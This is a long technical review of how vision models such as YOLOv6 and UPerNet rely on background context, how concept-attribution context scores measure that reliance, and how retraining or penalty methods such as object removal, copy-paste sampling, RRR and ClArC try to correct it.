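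A correlation of 0.69 means that the context score accounts for about half of the variation in sensitivity. The typical error is 16 to 20 points, so a concept that scores 0.50 could easily have a sensitivity of 0.35 or 0.65. The score is accurate enough to separate concepts that mostly concern the object from those that mostly concern the background, but not to rank concepts with similar scores. In the preprint, L-CRP's correlation was 0.55 on U-Net and 0.80 on YOLOv5, and agreement was best in the later layers, where features are more specialised.

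Some of the error probably comes from two problems with the set-up that have little to do with the quality of the heatmaps. First, half of the alterations leave the original background partly visible. If a concept relied entirely on the background and lost relevance in proportion to what the alteration removed, the full-strength alterations would lower its relevance by 100% and the blended ones by 50%. Its average sensitivity would then be 0.75, although its correct context score is 1. Second, the context scores used the detections in which each concept was most relevant, while the sensitivity used random ones.

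### Why activation overestimates context

Activation comes close to L-CRP in correlation but has about twice its error. A channel in a late layer of YOLOv6 that responds to the spotted skin of giraffes shows how this can happen. In a photograph of several giraffes, the channel is active on all of them. Each explanation covers only one box, so the other giraffes count as background. If three giraffes produced equal activation, the context score for one of them would be 0.67, even if the prediction used only the skin of the giraffe in the box. The L-CRP heatmap starts from the detector's score for that box and concentrates on that giraffe.

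Activation inflates the score in this way for many concepts, but it can still rank them roughly correctly. This is because a channel for giraffe skin is at least partly active inside the box, while a channel for sand may be active only outside it. Suppose three concepts have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and activation gives them context scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The scores correlate perfectly with the sensitivities, but each is 0.4 too high. An auditor who flagged all concepts with scores above 0.5 would flag two of them, although neither has a sensitivity above 0.5.

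The comparison also favored activation in one respect, because Dreyer and colleagues used L-CRP to choose the concepts and detections. Activation is better suited to measuring whether a feature is present. *ConceptScope* (2025), which looks for bias in datasets, reports a correlation of 0.71 between the activations of sparse-autoencoder features and an estimate of the concept's presence from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. That correlation is enough for studying a dataset, but not for auditing what a model uses.

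Dreyer and colleagues say that Grad-CAM also overestimates context because it rescales the activations. But multiplying a channel's map by a single positive number doesn't change the fraction that lies outside the object, so rescaling can't explain why Grad-CAM's correlation is 40 points below activation's. Negative weights might explain it, since they turn positive activation into negative attribution, which the context score ignores.

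### Scores for each class

A concept's context score can differ between classes, just as its reference images can. Dreyer and colleagues found a YOLOv6 channel for a wavy texture that appears in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. If its context score were 0.1 for beds, 0.1 for birds and 0.8 for boats, the average of 0.33 would suggest that the concept mostly concerns objects, and the auditor would miss that the model uses water to detect boats. The auditor therefore has to calculate a separate context score for each class, using only detections of that class and relevance that starts from the class's output score.

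Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to find background concepts for "person" in the same layer, which has 512 channels. They interpret these concepts as a kite, a horse that a person is sitting on, a beach, and a surfboard in splashing water. All four match common scenes in the training data. An auditor can test the effect of the kite or the horse by removing it from a photograph. The beach is harder to test because the auditor has to replace the whole scene. The surfboard channel combines an object with its surroundings, so removing only the board might leave part of the cue.

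Despite these findings, the model may still detect people elsewhere. A context score measures where the evidence for a concept lies, but not how important the concept is, so Dreyer and colleagues list each concept's mean relevance beside it. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much the background contributes. A concept with a context score of 0.95 that supplies 0.2% of the relevance for "person" contributes about 0.2% from the background. One with a score of 0.30 that supplies 8% contributes 2.4%, so it deserves attention first.

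### What the scores can miss

Most of the following objections are inferences from the formulas and the set-up, not published criticisms.

A box contains background that the context score counts as part of the object. Suppose a concept responds to grass, and 60% of its attribution lies inside a giraffe's box, between the legs and under the belly. The score is 0.40 with the box but 1.00 with the giraffe's mask. If the auditor also leaves the whole box unchanged when altering the background, the sensitivity will be too low as well, and the two scores may agree even though both are wrong. MS COCO provides masks, so an auditor can use them for detectors too. But masks depend on the annotators' choices. The tap above the sink, for example, would count as context even if the auditor considers it part of the sink.

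The context score also doesn't account for the object's size. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 0.99 for a frisbee that covers 1% of the image and 0.40 for a bus that covers 60%. An older measure, the outside–inside ratio, corrects for this by dividing the average relevance outside the object by the average inside it, so the even heatmap would get a ratio of 1 for both objects. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) uses this ratio to compare attribution methods.

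However, that correction would hide context influence that is spread over many pixels. In the earlier example, twelve context pixels supplied 24% of the target score, and the outside–inside ratio was about 0.11. If the same influence is spread over 1,200 pixels, the context still supplies 24%, but the ratio falls to about 0.001. The context score is therefore the better measure of total use, but the auditor should compare it with the background's share of the image, especially for small objects.

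The context score excludes negative attribution. Suppose a concept has a positive attribution of 9 on the object and 1 in the background, and a negative attribution of −6 in the background. Its context score is 0.10 and its total relevance is 4. If removing the background leaves only the 9, the relevance rises from 4 to 9 and the sensitivity is 0.56. The background strongly suppresses this concept's contribution, although the low context score suggests that it hardly matters.

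*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values in a similar ratio, because it evaluates where attribution falls, not its sign. In this example, absolute values would put 7/16 (0.44) of the attribution in the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead scores the two signs separately, with a measure that is high when positive attribution lies inside the mask and negative attribution lies outside it. The example would score well on that measure, although the −6 is a warning in a context audit. Separate totals for each sign would show it, provided the auditor uses the ε or γ rule.

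Averages can hide rare cases. Suppose a channel for stripes has a context score of 0.05 in 14 images of zebras and 0.95 in one image of a pedestrian crossing. The average is 0.11, although the crossing image may be the one that matters for a driving system. Taking only the 50 most relevant concepts can cause a similar problem, since a concept that matters in 5% of a class's images may have too low an average relevance to be included.

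An auditor can reduce this risk by reporting the highest scores as well as the mean, and by scoring unusual images separately. Gairola and colleagues' sorting method would suit the separate scoring. They put an image in the typical group only if it contains a typical companion of the object and no atypical one, and in the atypical group only if the reverse is true. This excludes images with both kinds of companion, which would blur the comparison.

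### Whether the check is independent

Sensitivity is a change in relevance, so the validation uses the same method to produce the L-CRP scores and to test them. If LRP assigned relevance to the wrong channels or pixels, the error could affect both the scores and the sensitivities and make them agree. The validation also favours L-CRP over activation, because it tests activation scores against changes in relevance too.

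A concept's relevance can change for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Suppose an object channel contributes 4 to a logit, a background channel contributes 2, and another channel contributes −1, so the logit is 5. The z⁺ rule divides the 5 between the two positive channels in proportion to their contributions, so the object channel gets 3.33. If altering the background reduces the background channel to zero, the logit falls to 3, and the object channel gets all of it. The object channel's relevance has fallen by 10%, although its contribution is still 4.

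The comparison is still useful because Dreyer and colleagues could have found no correlation. The context score is computed from where attribution falls in unaltered images, and its formula doesn't guarantee that a concept's relevance will change when the background does. The result supports the claim that the heatmaps locate the sources of a concept's relevance, but it gives little evidence about whether that relevance matches what the prediction depends on.

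Altering the background with noise or flat colours might itself change a concept's relevance, just as blank areas can change a prediction. Zlotnikov and colleagues' natural backgrounds, which they grade by compatibility with the object, would make a better test. If a concept depends on typical surroundings, its relevance should change more on an incompatible background than on a compatible one, while pasting artefacts should affect relevance on both.

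*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* shows how to test a concept's dependence on background without using relevance. It trains Net2Vec and similar concept detectors on the layers of seven networks, including YOLOv5 and DETR, then pastes the objects onto real backgrounds and measures how well the detectors still outline them. Averaged over the networks, the IoU for trains was 32.5% lower on backgrounds of machinery than on arbitrary backgrounds, and 16.6% higher on open land.

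Such differences can come from the images used to train the concept detector or from the network itself. The study also includes detectors trained on randomised backgrounds. If a difference persists with these, the network's own features are a likely cause. But a background can also make a concept harder to outline even if the network has learned no bias. The IoU for potted plants fell by 16.5% in front of gardens, perhaps because gardens are full of other plants. With the same kind of detector, roads lowered the IoU by 10.9% for boats but changed it by only 0.2% or less for cows and horses, although the paper describes the drops from road scenes as consistent.

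An auditor could adapt this test to L-CRP's channels by recording a channel's activation on the object before and after changing the background. If the activation changes, the channel depends on the surroundings, regardless of the relevance LRP assigns to it. Determining whether the mask or box depends on the channel requires a separate test of the prediction.

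## Confirming a suspected shortcut and correcting it

A high context score makes a concept suspicious, but the auditor still has to show that the prediction changes without the concept. The auditor can edit the suspected cue out of the image, which tests the whole model, or zero the channels that respond to the cue, which tests one route through the network. Dreyer and colleagues did both with YOLOv6 in a case involving a frisbee and a dog.

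### The frisbee and the dog

In a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, L-CRP showed that channels for dog features were relevant to YOLOv6's detection of the frisbee. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog by inpainting, the model missed the frisbee. They then zeroed three dog channels in a late layer of 512 channels and ran the model on a set of frisbee images. This lowered the "frisbee" logit by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was no dog.

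The images without dogs are a necessary control because the channels that people labeled "dog" might also respond to something in the frisbee itself, such as its curved rim. Zeroing them would then lower the logit whether or not a dog was present, so the drop would not be evidence of context dependence.

The control still leaves one alternative explanation. The dog channels are probably close to zero in images without a dog, so zeroing them changes almost nothing. In images with a dog, zeroing them switches off active channels, and the logit could fall because later layers handle this unfamiliar state badly. To check, the auditor can take the images with dogs and zero three other channels that are equally active but have little relevance to "frisbee". If the logit again falls by 6%, the drop is not specific to the dog channels.

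A 6% drop can cause a missed detection because a detector reports a box only if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a logit of 1.0. If every logit falls by 6%, the detector still reports a frisbee whose logit drops from 3.0 to 2.82, but misses one whose logit drops from 1.05 to 0.99. Individual drops can also be much larger than the average. If the logit falls by 60% in one image and doesn't change in nine others, the average drop is 6%.

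Inpainting also removes more evidence than zeroing three channels, because the rest of the layer and any connections that bypass it can still carry information about the dog. Removing the dog may even stop the detector from generating a well-placed box, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found that this failure was the more common cause of misses on changed backgrounds. The inpainted patch could also have contributed, so the auditor should run the mirrored-edit control here too.

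The edited photograph shows that removing the dog can make the model miss a frisbee, but it is a single image. The 6% figure comes from more images and suggests that these three channels usually matter little.

### Surfboards and people

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the channel test with surfboards and people. People appear in 97% of surfboard images, but surfboards appear in only 5% of images of people. Zeroing person channels affected surfboard detections more than zeroing surfboard channels affected person detections.

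The training data would lead one to expect this. If 5,000 of 10,000 training images contain a person, then 250 of those also contain a surfboard, and about 8 images show a surfboard without a person. A model that found surfboards only next to people would fail on 8 of 258 surfboard images, while one that found people only next to surfboards would fail on 4,750 of the 5,000 images with people. The 8 failures would add very little to the training loss, but the 4,750 would add a lot.

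Dreyer and colleagues give a similar explanation, which is that people appear in a much greater variety of contexts than surfboards. However, one pair of classes can't establish the cause. People are also larger than surfboards in many photographs, and a surfboard may be half under water, so the image may contain more direct evidence of the person. Repeating the test on many pairs of classes, and comparing the size of the effect with how often each class appears without the other, would help separate these explanations.

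Dreyer and colleagues' preprint shows four images in which zeroing three person channels made the surfboard detection disappear. Thus, as little as 0.6% of a layer's channels can determine whether the model reports an object. But they chose these images because the detection disappeared, and they do not report how many surfboards they tested, so we can't tell how often this happens.

To estimate the rate, an auditor can zero the same channels for every surfboard the model detects in a test set, keep the confidence threshold fixed and count the lost boxes. Zeroing random sets of three channels would give a baseline. Images of surfboards without people, the equivalent of the frisbees without dogs, are harder to obtain. If the test set resembles the training data, only about 3 in 100 surfboard images lack a person, so the auditor may have to collect photographs of boards on racks or empty beaches.

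### When dependence on context is harmful

After confirming that YOLOv6 uses people to find surfboards, developers still have to decide whether to correct it. The decision depends partly on how often surfboards will appear without people where the model is used. In a photo library of surfing competitions, nearly every board appears with a surfer. A rescue drone might be looking for a board without its surfer, so detecting boards without people would matter there even though such images are rare in the training data.

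*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Neighbouring objects in satellite images usually share a class, so using the neighbours improves predictions on average but makes them worse for objects that differ from their neighbours, such as one collapsed house in an intact street.

The cost of a miss matters as well. A rough estimate of the harm per object is

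expected harm = p · d · c

where p is the share of objects that lack the usual context, d is how much the miss rate rises for them, and c is the cost of one miss. Suppose the miss rate for surfboards is 20 percentage points higher without a person. If 3% of the boards in the photo library are alone, the model misses an extra 0.6% of all boards, and each miss costs little. If 90% of the boards the drone looks for are alone, it misses an extra 18%, and a miss could cost a life. The same model could be acceptable in one application and dangerous in the other. An auditor should make a separate estimate for false alarms, where the context appears without the object.

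The value of d has to come from measurements on objects in unusual settings, because the amount of attribution on the background does not determine it. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) gives an example from image classification, using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the Waterbirds dataset, where water birds usually appear by water and land birds on land. The context supplied about 46% of the prediction score on average. Accuracy was 98% on birds in their usual surroundings and 41% on birds in the opposite surroundings. Guessing would give 50%, so the background must often have outweighed the bird in the mismatched images.

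A single average over all test images would hide much of this. If only 5% of the images were mismatched, a model that failed on all of them and got the rest right would still be about 95% accurate. Researchers working on such correlations therefore often judge a model by its worst group, the images where the cue and the label disagree. For surfboards, this means reporting separate scores for boards with and without people, along with the number of images behind each score.

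### Training on unusual combinations

If the dependence is harmful, the most direct remedy is to train the model on images of objects without their usual context. Shetty and colleagues did this for segmentation by adding images to UPerNet's training data in which some objects had been removed and the gaps filled in. In the loss, they either ignored the filled pixels or penalised the model for assigning the removed class to them.

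The choice of objects to remove mattered. The original UPerNet had a mean IoU of 0.377 on ADE20k. Removing random objects lowered it to 0.320, probably because these were often beds, sofas or mountains, which inpainting handles badly. Favouring small objects brought it back to 0.379. The best version, at 0.385, penalised predictions of the removed class and mostly removed classes the model already segmented well, which left the difficult ones in the images for training.

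The model also became less sensitive to object removal. Removing the class that most affected pillows noticeably changed pillow IoU in 32% of images, down from 53%. The share fell from 21% to 9% for roads and from 22% to 14% for sidewalks. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the model had trained on inpainted images and could have learned to ignore the traces of inpainting. Scores also improved on unedited images of streets without cars, which have no such traces.

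For detectors, Gairola and colleagues add objects instead of removing them. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), changes which objects a copy-and-paste augmentation inserts into a training image. It takes the largest object in the image, a, and picks a class j to paste with probability

P(j | a) ∝ exp( β · (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2 )

where β is 3.5, and classes that never occur with a count as having an NPMI of −1. A class that never occurs with a is therefore about 12 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.4. Ordinary copy-and-paste methods pick classes without regard to what is already in the image. In the final stage of training, Gairola and colleagues also add a small number of generated scenes with atypical combinations, and then average the resulting weights with those of the earlier model.

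The table compares results on unedited photographs before and after each remedy. For UPerNet, "usual context" means streets with cars and "unusual context" means streets without them. For the detectors, the terms refer to typical and atypical companion objects. UPerNet's scores are IoU and the detectors' are average precision, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Remedy | Usual context | Unusual context |
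|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, road | Object removal | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| UPerNet, sidewalk | Object removal | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Co-DINO | Copy-paste with AAS | 53.2 → 54.0 | 44.0 → 45.5 |
| Co-DINO | Mosaic | 53.2 → 46.1 | 44.0 → 39.7 |
| Grounding DINO | X-Paste with AAS | 57.7 → 59.7 | 51.4 → 53.7 |

Most of the gap between usual and unusual contexts remains in every successful case. The gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.19 for sidewalks, and from 9.2 to 8.5 points for Co-DINO, a transformer-based detector. Mosaic, which combines several training images into one, reduces Co-DINO's gap further, to 6.4 points, but only by making the detector worse in both contexts. An auditor who compared only the gaps would therefore choose the version of Co-DINO that performs worst in both.

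The Grounding DINO row also overstates what AAS contributes, because the baseline model had not been fine-tuned on MS COCO. Fine-tuning with only X-Paste, a copy-and-paste method that also uses generated objects, raised the atypical score to 54.1, and adding AAS lowered it to 53.7.

The improvements are much larger on Gairola and colleagues' generated test scenes, where X-Paste and AAS together reduced Co-DINO's gap from 6.3 to 1.0 points. The extra training scenes were different images from the test scenes but came from the same generator, so some of this gain may reflect familiarity with generated pictures. That can't explain all of the gain, because X-Paste had already reduced the gap to 1.7 points without those scenes. The results on photographs better indicate how much a user would gain.

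Recent work by Zlotnikov and colleagues also supports this approach, though it offers fewer comparisons. They trained detectors on images with altered object positions or backgrounds. Each of these detectors did better than one trained on the original dataset alone, on both ordinary and altered images. They present this as a proof of concept that recovers part of the lost accuracy.

In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) change the network instead of the images. They suspect that pooling, which merges neighbouring values in a convolutional network, mixes information from the object and the background. They instead pool the two regions separately, and report more robust detection in new domains and on random backgrounds. The method requires a foreground mask as an additional input, so anyone using it needs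 a source of masks.

The evidence for segmentation is older. Shetty and colleagues' figures come from one convolutional network in 2018, and it is uncertain how much a current model would gain from the same training.

### Penalising or suppressing the cue

Changing the training images works without knowing which channels carry the cue. Other remedies start from an explanation of the model. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine several of them in a cycle with four steps:

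1. Find a suspicious cue, either by inspecting concepts with CRP or by clustering explanations and looking for unusual groups.
2. Label the images that contain the cue and locate it in each one.
3. Correct the model.
4. Test the corrected model on images with the cue, and repeat the cycle if another cue turns up.

The cycle comes from the same group at Fraunhofer HHI as L-CRP, but Pahde and colleagues tested it only on models that make one prediction per image. These models classified skin lesions or estimated a child's age from a hand X-ray. In the X-rays, CRP exposed a shortcut that clustering had missed. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand.

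To locate a cue automatically, Pahde and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on images with the cue from those on images without it. This gives a direction h, which they trace back to the pixels with LRP. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle by using this direction to find affected images that the first search missed, and then retraining the classifier on the improved labels.

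Pahde and colleagues compared four corrections. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L + λ · ‖ M ⊙ ∂L/∂x ‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, x the image, and M a mask that is 1 on the cue and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is large if small changes to the cue would change the loss, so training lowers the model's sensitivity to those pixels. Pahde and colleagues used a more stable variant based on how closely the gradient map matches the mask. CDEP, another penalty, uses importance scores from the forward pass instead of gradients.

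The other two corrections, both forms of ClArC, change a layer's activations directly:

a′ = a + γh

After training, Projective ClArC chooses γ so that the activation along the cue's direction h equals its average in images without the cue. If that average is 1 and an image with the cue has a value of 5, the method subtracts 4. This is less disruptive than setting a channel to zero, because the later layers often receive a value of 1. Augmentive ClArC instead adds the cue's direction to every image's activations during fine-tuning, so the cue no longer helps distinguish the classes.

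In one test, Pahde and colleagues added text to some training images of one class of skin lesion. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18.

| Correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with text in every image | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| CDEP | 22.2% | 59.4% | 87.9% |
| Augmentive ClArC | 38.4% | 45.3% | 88.9% |
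| Projective ClArC | 33.6% | 34.4% | 89.1% |

RRR more than doubled accuracy on images with the text but lowered accuracy on the original images by 4.7 points. Some of that drop may come from losing the shortcut, since the text helps on original images where it still appears with its class. Projective ClArC barely lowered accuracy on the original images but did not improve it on images with the text.

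The gains were much smaller for band-aids, a cue that occurs naturally in the data. On images with a band-aid added, no correction improved the ResNet's accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and the largest gain for any of the three networks was 2.9 points. The comparison isn't exact, because a band-aid pasted onto a test image can cover part of the lesion. A cue can also be too strong for these corrections. In a VGG-16, accuracy on images with the text was 19.1% before correction and only 32.4% with RRR, and no other method exceeded 21.0%. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers, which they thought was not enough for the model to learn another way of recognising the lesions.

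Setpal and Liu build the penalty into the classification loss. They work with the evidence for the correct class over a rival at each position of the last convolutional layer. Ordinary training lowers the loss whenever this evidence favours the correct class, wherever it lies. Their loss treats evidence at background positions as a cost, whichever class it favours. For two classes, where o is the total evidence on the object and b_i the evidence at background position i, the two losses are

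ordinary loss = log( 1 + exp( −o − Σ_i b_i ) )

regularised loss = log( 1 + exp( −o + Σ_i |b_i| ) )

Suppose the object supplies 2 units of evidence for "cow" over "horse", and a single background position supplies 1. Removing the background evidence would raise the ordinary loss from 0.05 to 0.13 but lower the regularised loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Regularised training therefore favours dropping the background even when it points to the right answer. Training requires masks, which can be rough, but the finished model runs without them. Setpal and Liu report consistent improvements on several datasets, all for image classification.

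This may not work for segmentation. In the earlier two-channel example, the context reached the logits through channel B, whose relevance inside the network lay at the object's positions, so a penalty on background positions in that layer would have missed it. RRR penalises sensitivity to the input pixels, so it should be a better starting point, though this is an inference from the formulas, not a published result.

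Suppressing context channels after training can also make a detector miss more objects. Suppose a frisbee's logit next to a dog is 1.05, with 0.90 from the frisbee and 0.15 from the dog, and the detection threshold is 1.0. The detector finds the frisbee only when the dog is present. Suppressing the dog channels lowers the logit to 0.90, so the detector misses the frisbee even with the dog there. In the same way, surfboard detections disappeared when Dreyer and colleagues zeroed person channels. Suppression could still help against false alarms, where a dog alone makes the detector report a frisbee. To find more frisbees without dogs, the model has to be trained to learn more from the frisbee itself.

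### How a remedy can fail

A correction can take away context that the model needed. Shetty and colleagues also trained UPerNet on three classes (car, road and sidewalk). With all the training images, object removal raised the score from 0.670 to 0.675 on images with only one of the classes, but lowered it from 0.797 to 0.754 on images with several. When every training image showed at least two classes, object removal raised the score from 0.520 to 0.646 on images with one class and from 0.713 to 0.86 on images with several. Object removal may help most when the training data contains few objects on their own. But it is odd that the corrected model did better on images with several classes when it had fewer training images, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of the difference is chance.

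Rerunning the ordinary test set would reveal a loss of useful context, as long as the auditor breaks the results down by class and object size. Performance is most likely to drop on small or blurred objects, because their own pixels contain the least evidence, and an average over all objects could hide that drop.

The model may also replace one shortcut with another. A detector that stops using dogs to find frisbees could start using grass, or a person with a raised arm. Repeating the test with the dogs removed would suggest that the correction had worked, because the new cue is still in the picture. Replacing the whole background would reveal the new dependence. The auditor should also recalculate the context scores for all channels and collect new reference images, since retraining can change what a channel responds to. Checking only the three old dog channels could miss dog features that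 have moved to other channels.

Pahde and colleagues accounted for this risk when they corrected a VGG-16 for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the model wouldn't relearn a cue. Over the three rounds, relevance on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and relevance on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%. Relevance on skin markers fell from 18.4% to 12.8% after two rounds, then rose to 14.6% after the correction for rulers. Even this small rise is a reason for the auditor to retest every known cue after each correction. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%.

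A remedy that reduces bias on average can still increase it for some pairs of objects and contexts. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) compares feature splitting with its own method, DecoupleGen, on image classifiers, using a bias score where lower is better. For microwaves and cabinets, feature splitting lowered the score by 0.13, while DecoupleGen raised it by 0.11. For a computer mouse and a keyboard, feature splitting raised the score by 0.05, while DecoupleGen lowered it by 0.13. Some of these changes are close to the margin of error, but they are a good reason to test the pair that prompted the correction.

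Attribution maps are weak evidence that a correction worked, especially if the correction penalised attribution directly. Augmentive ClArC raised an EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the added text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so the correction would have looked like a failure on heatmaps alone. A penalty can also train the model to keep relevance off the background while its predictions depend on the background as much as before, which makes a failed correction look successful. The auditor should therefore repeat the test that first confirmed the shortcut, with the same images and threshold, and also test the model on unedited photographs of objects in unusual settings, using only photographs that were not part of the correction.

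The choice of score matters when repeating these tests on segmentation models. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) points out that a mask can keep a plausible shape while its label changes, and that overlap measures such as IoU can blur the difference between outline errors and label errors. If a model outlines a cow perfectly but labels half of it "horse", the IoU for "cow" is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the model finds only half of the cow and labels the rest as background, so a correction that turned one error into the other would leave the IoU unchanged. To show which error remains, one score could measure how well the model outlines animals of any kind, and another could measure the share of correctly outlined pixels that have the right label.
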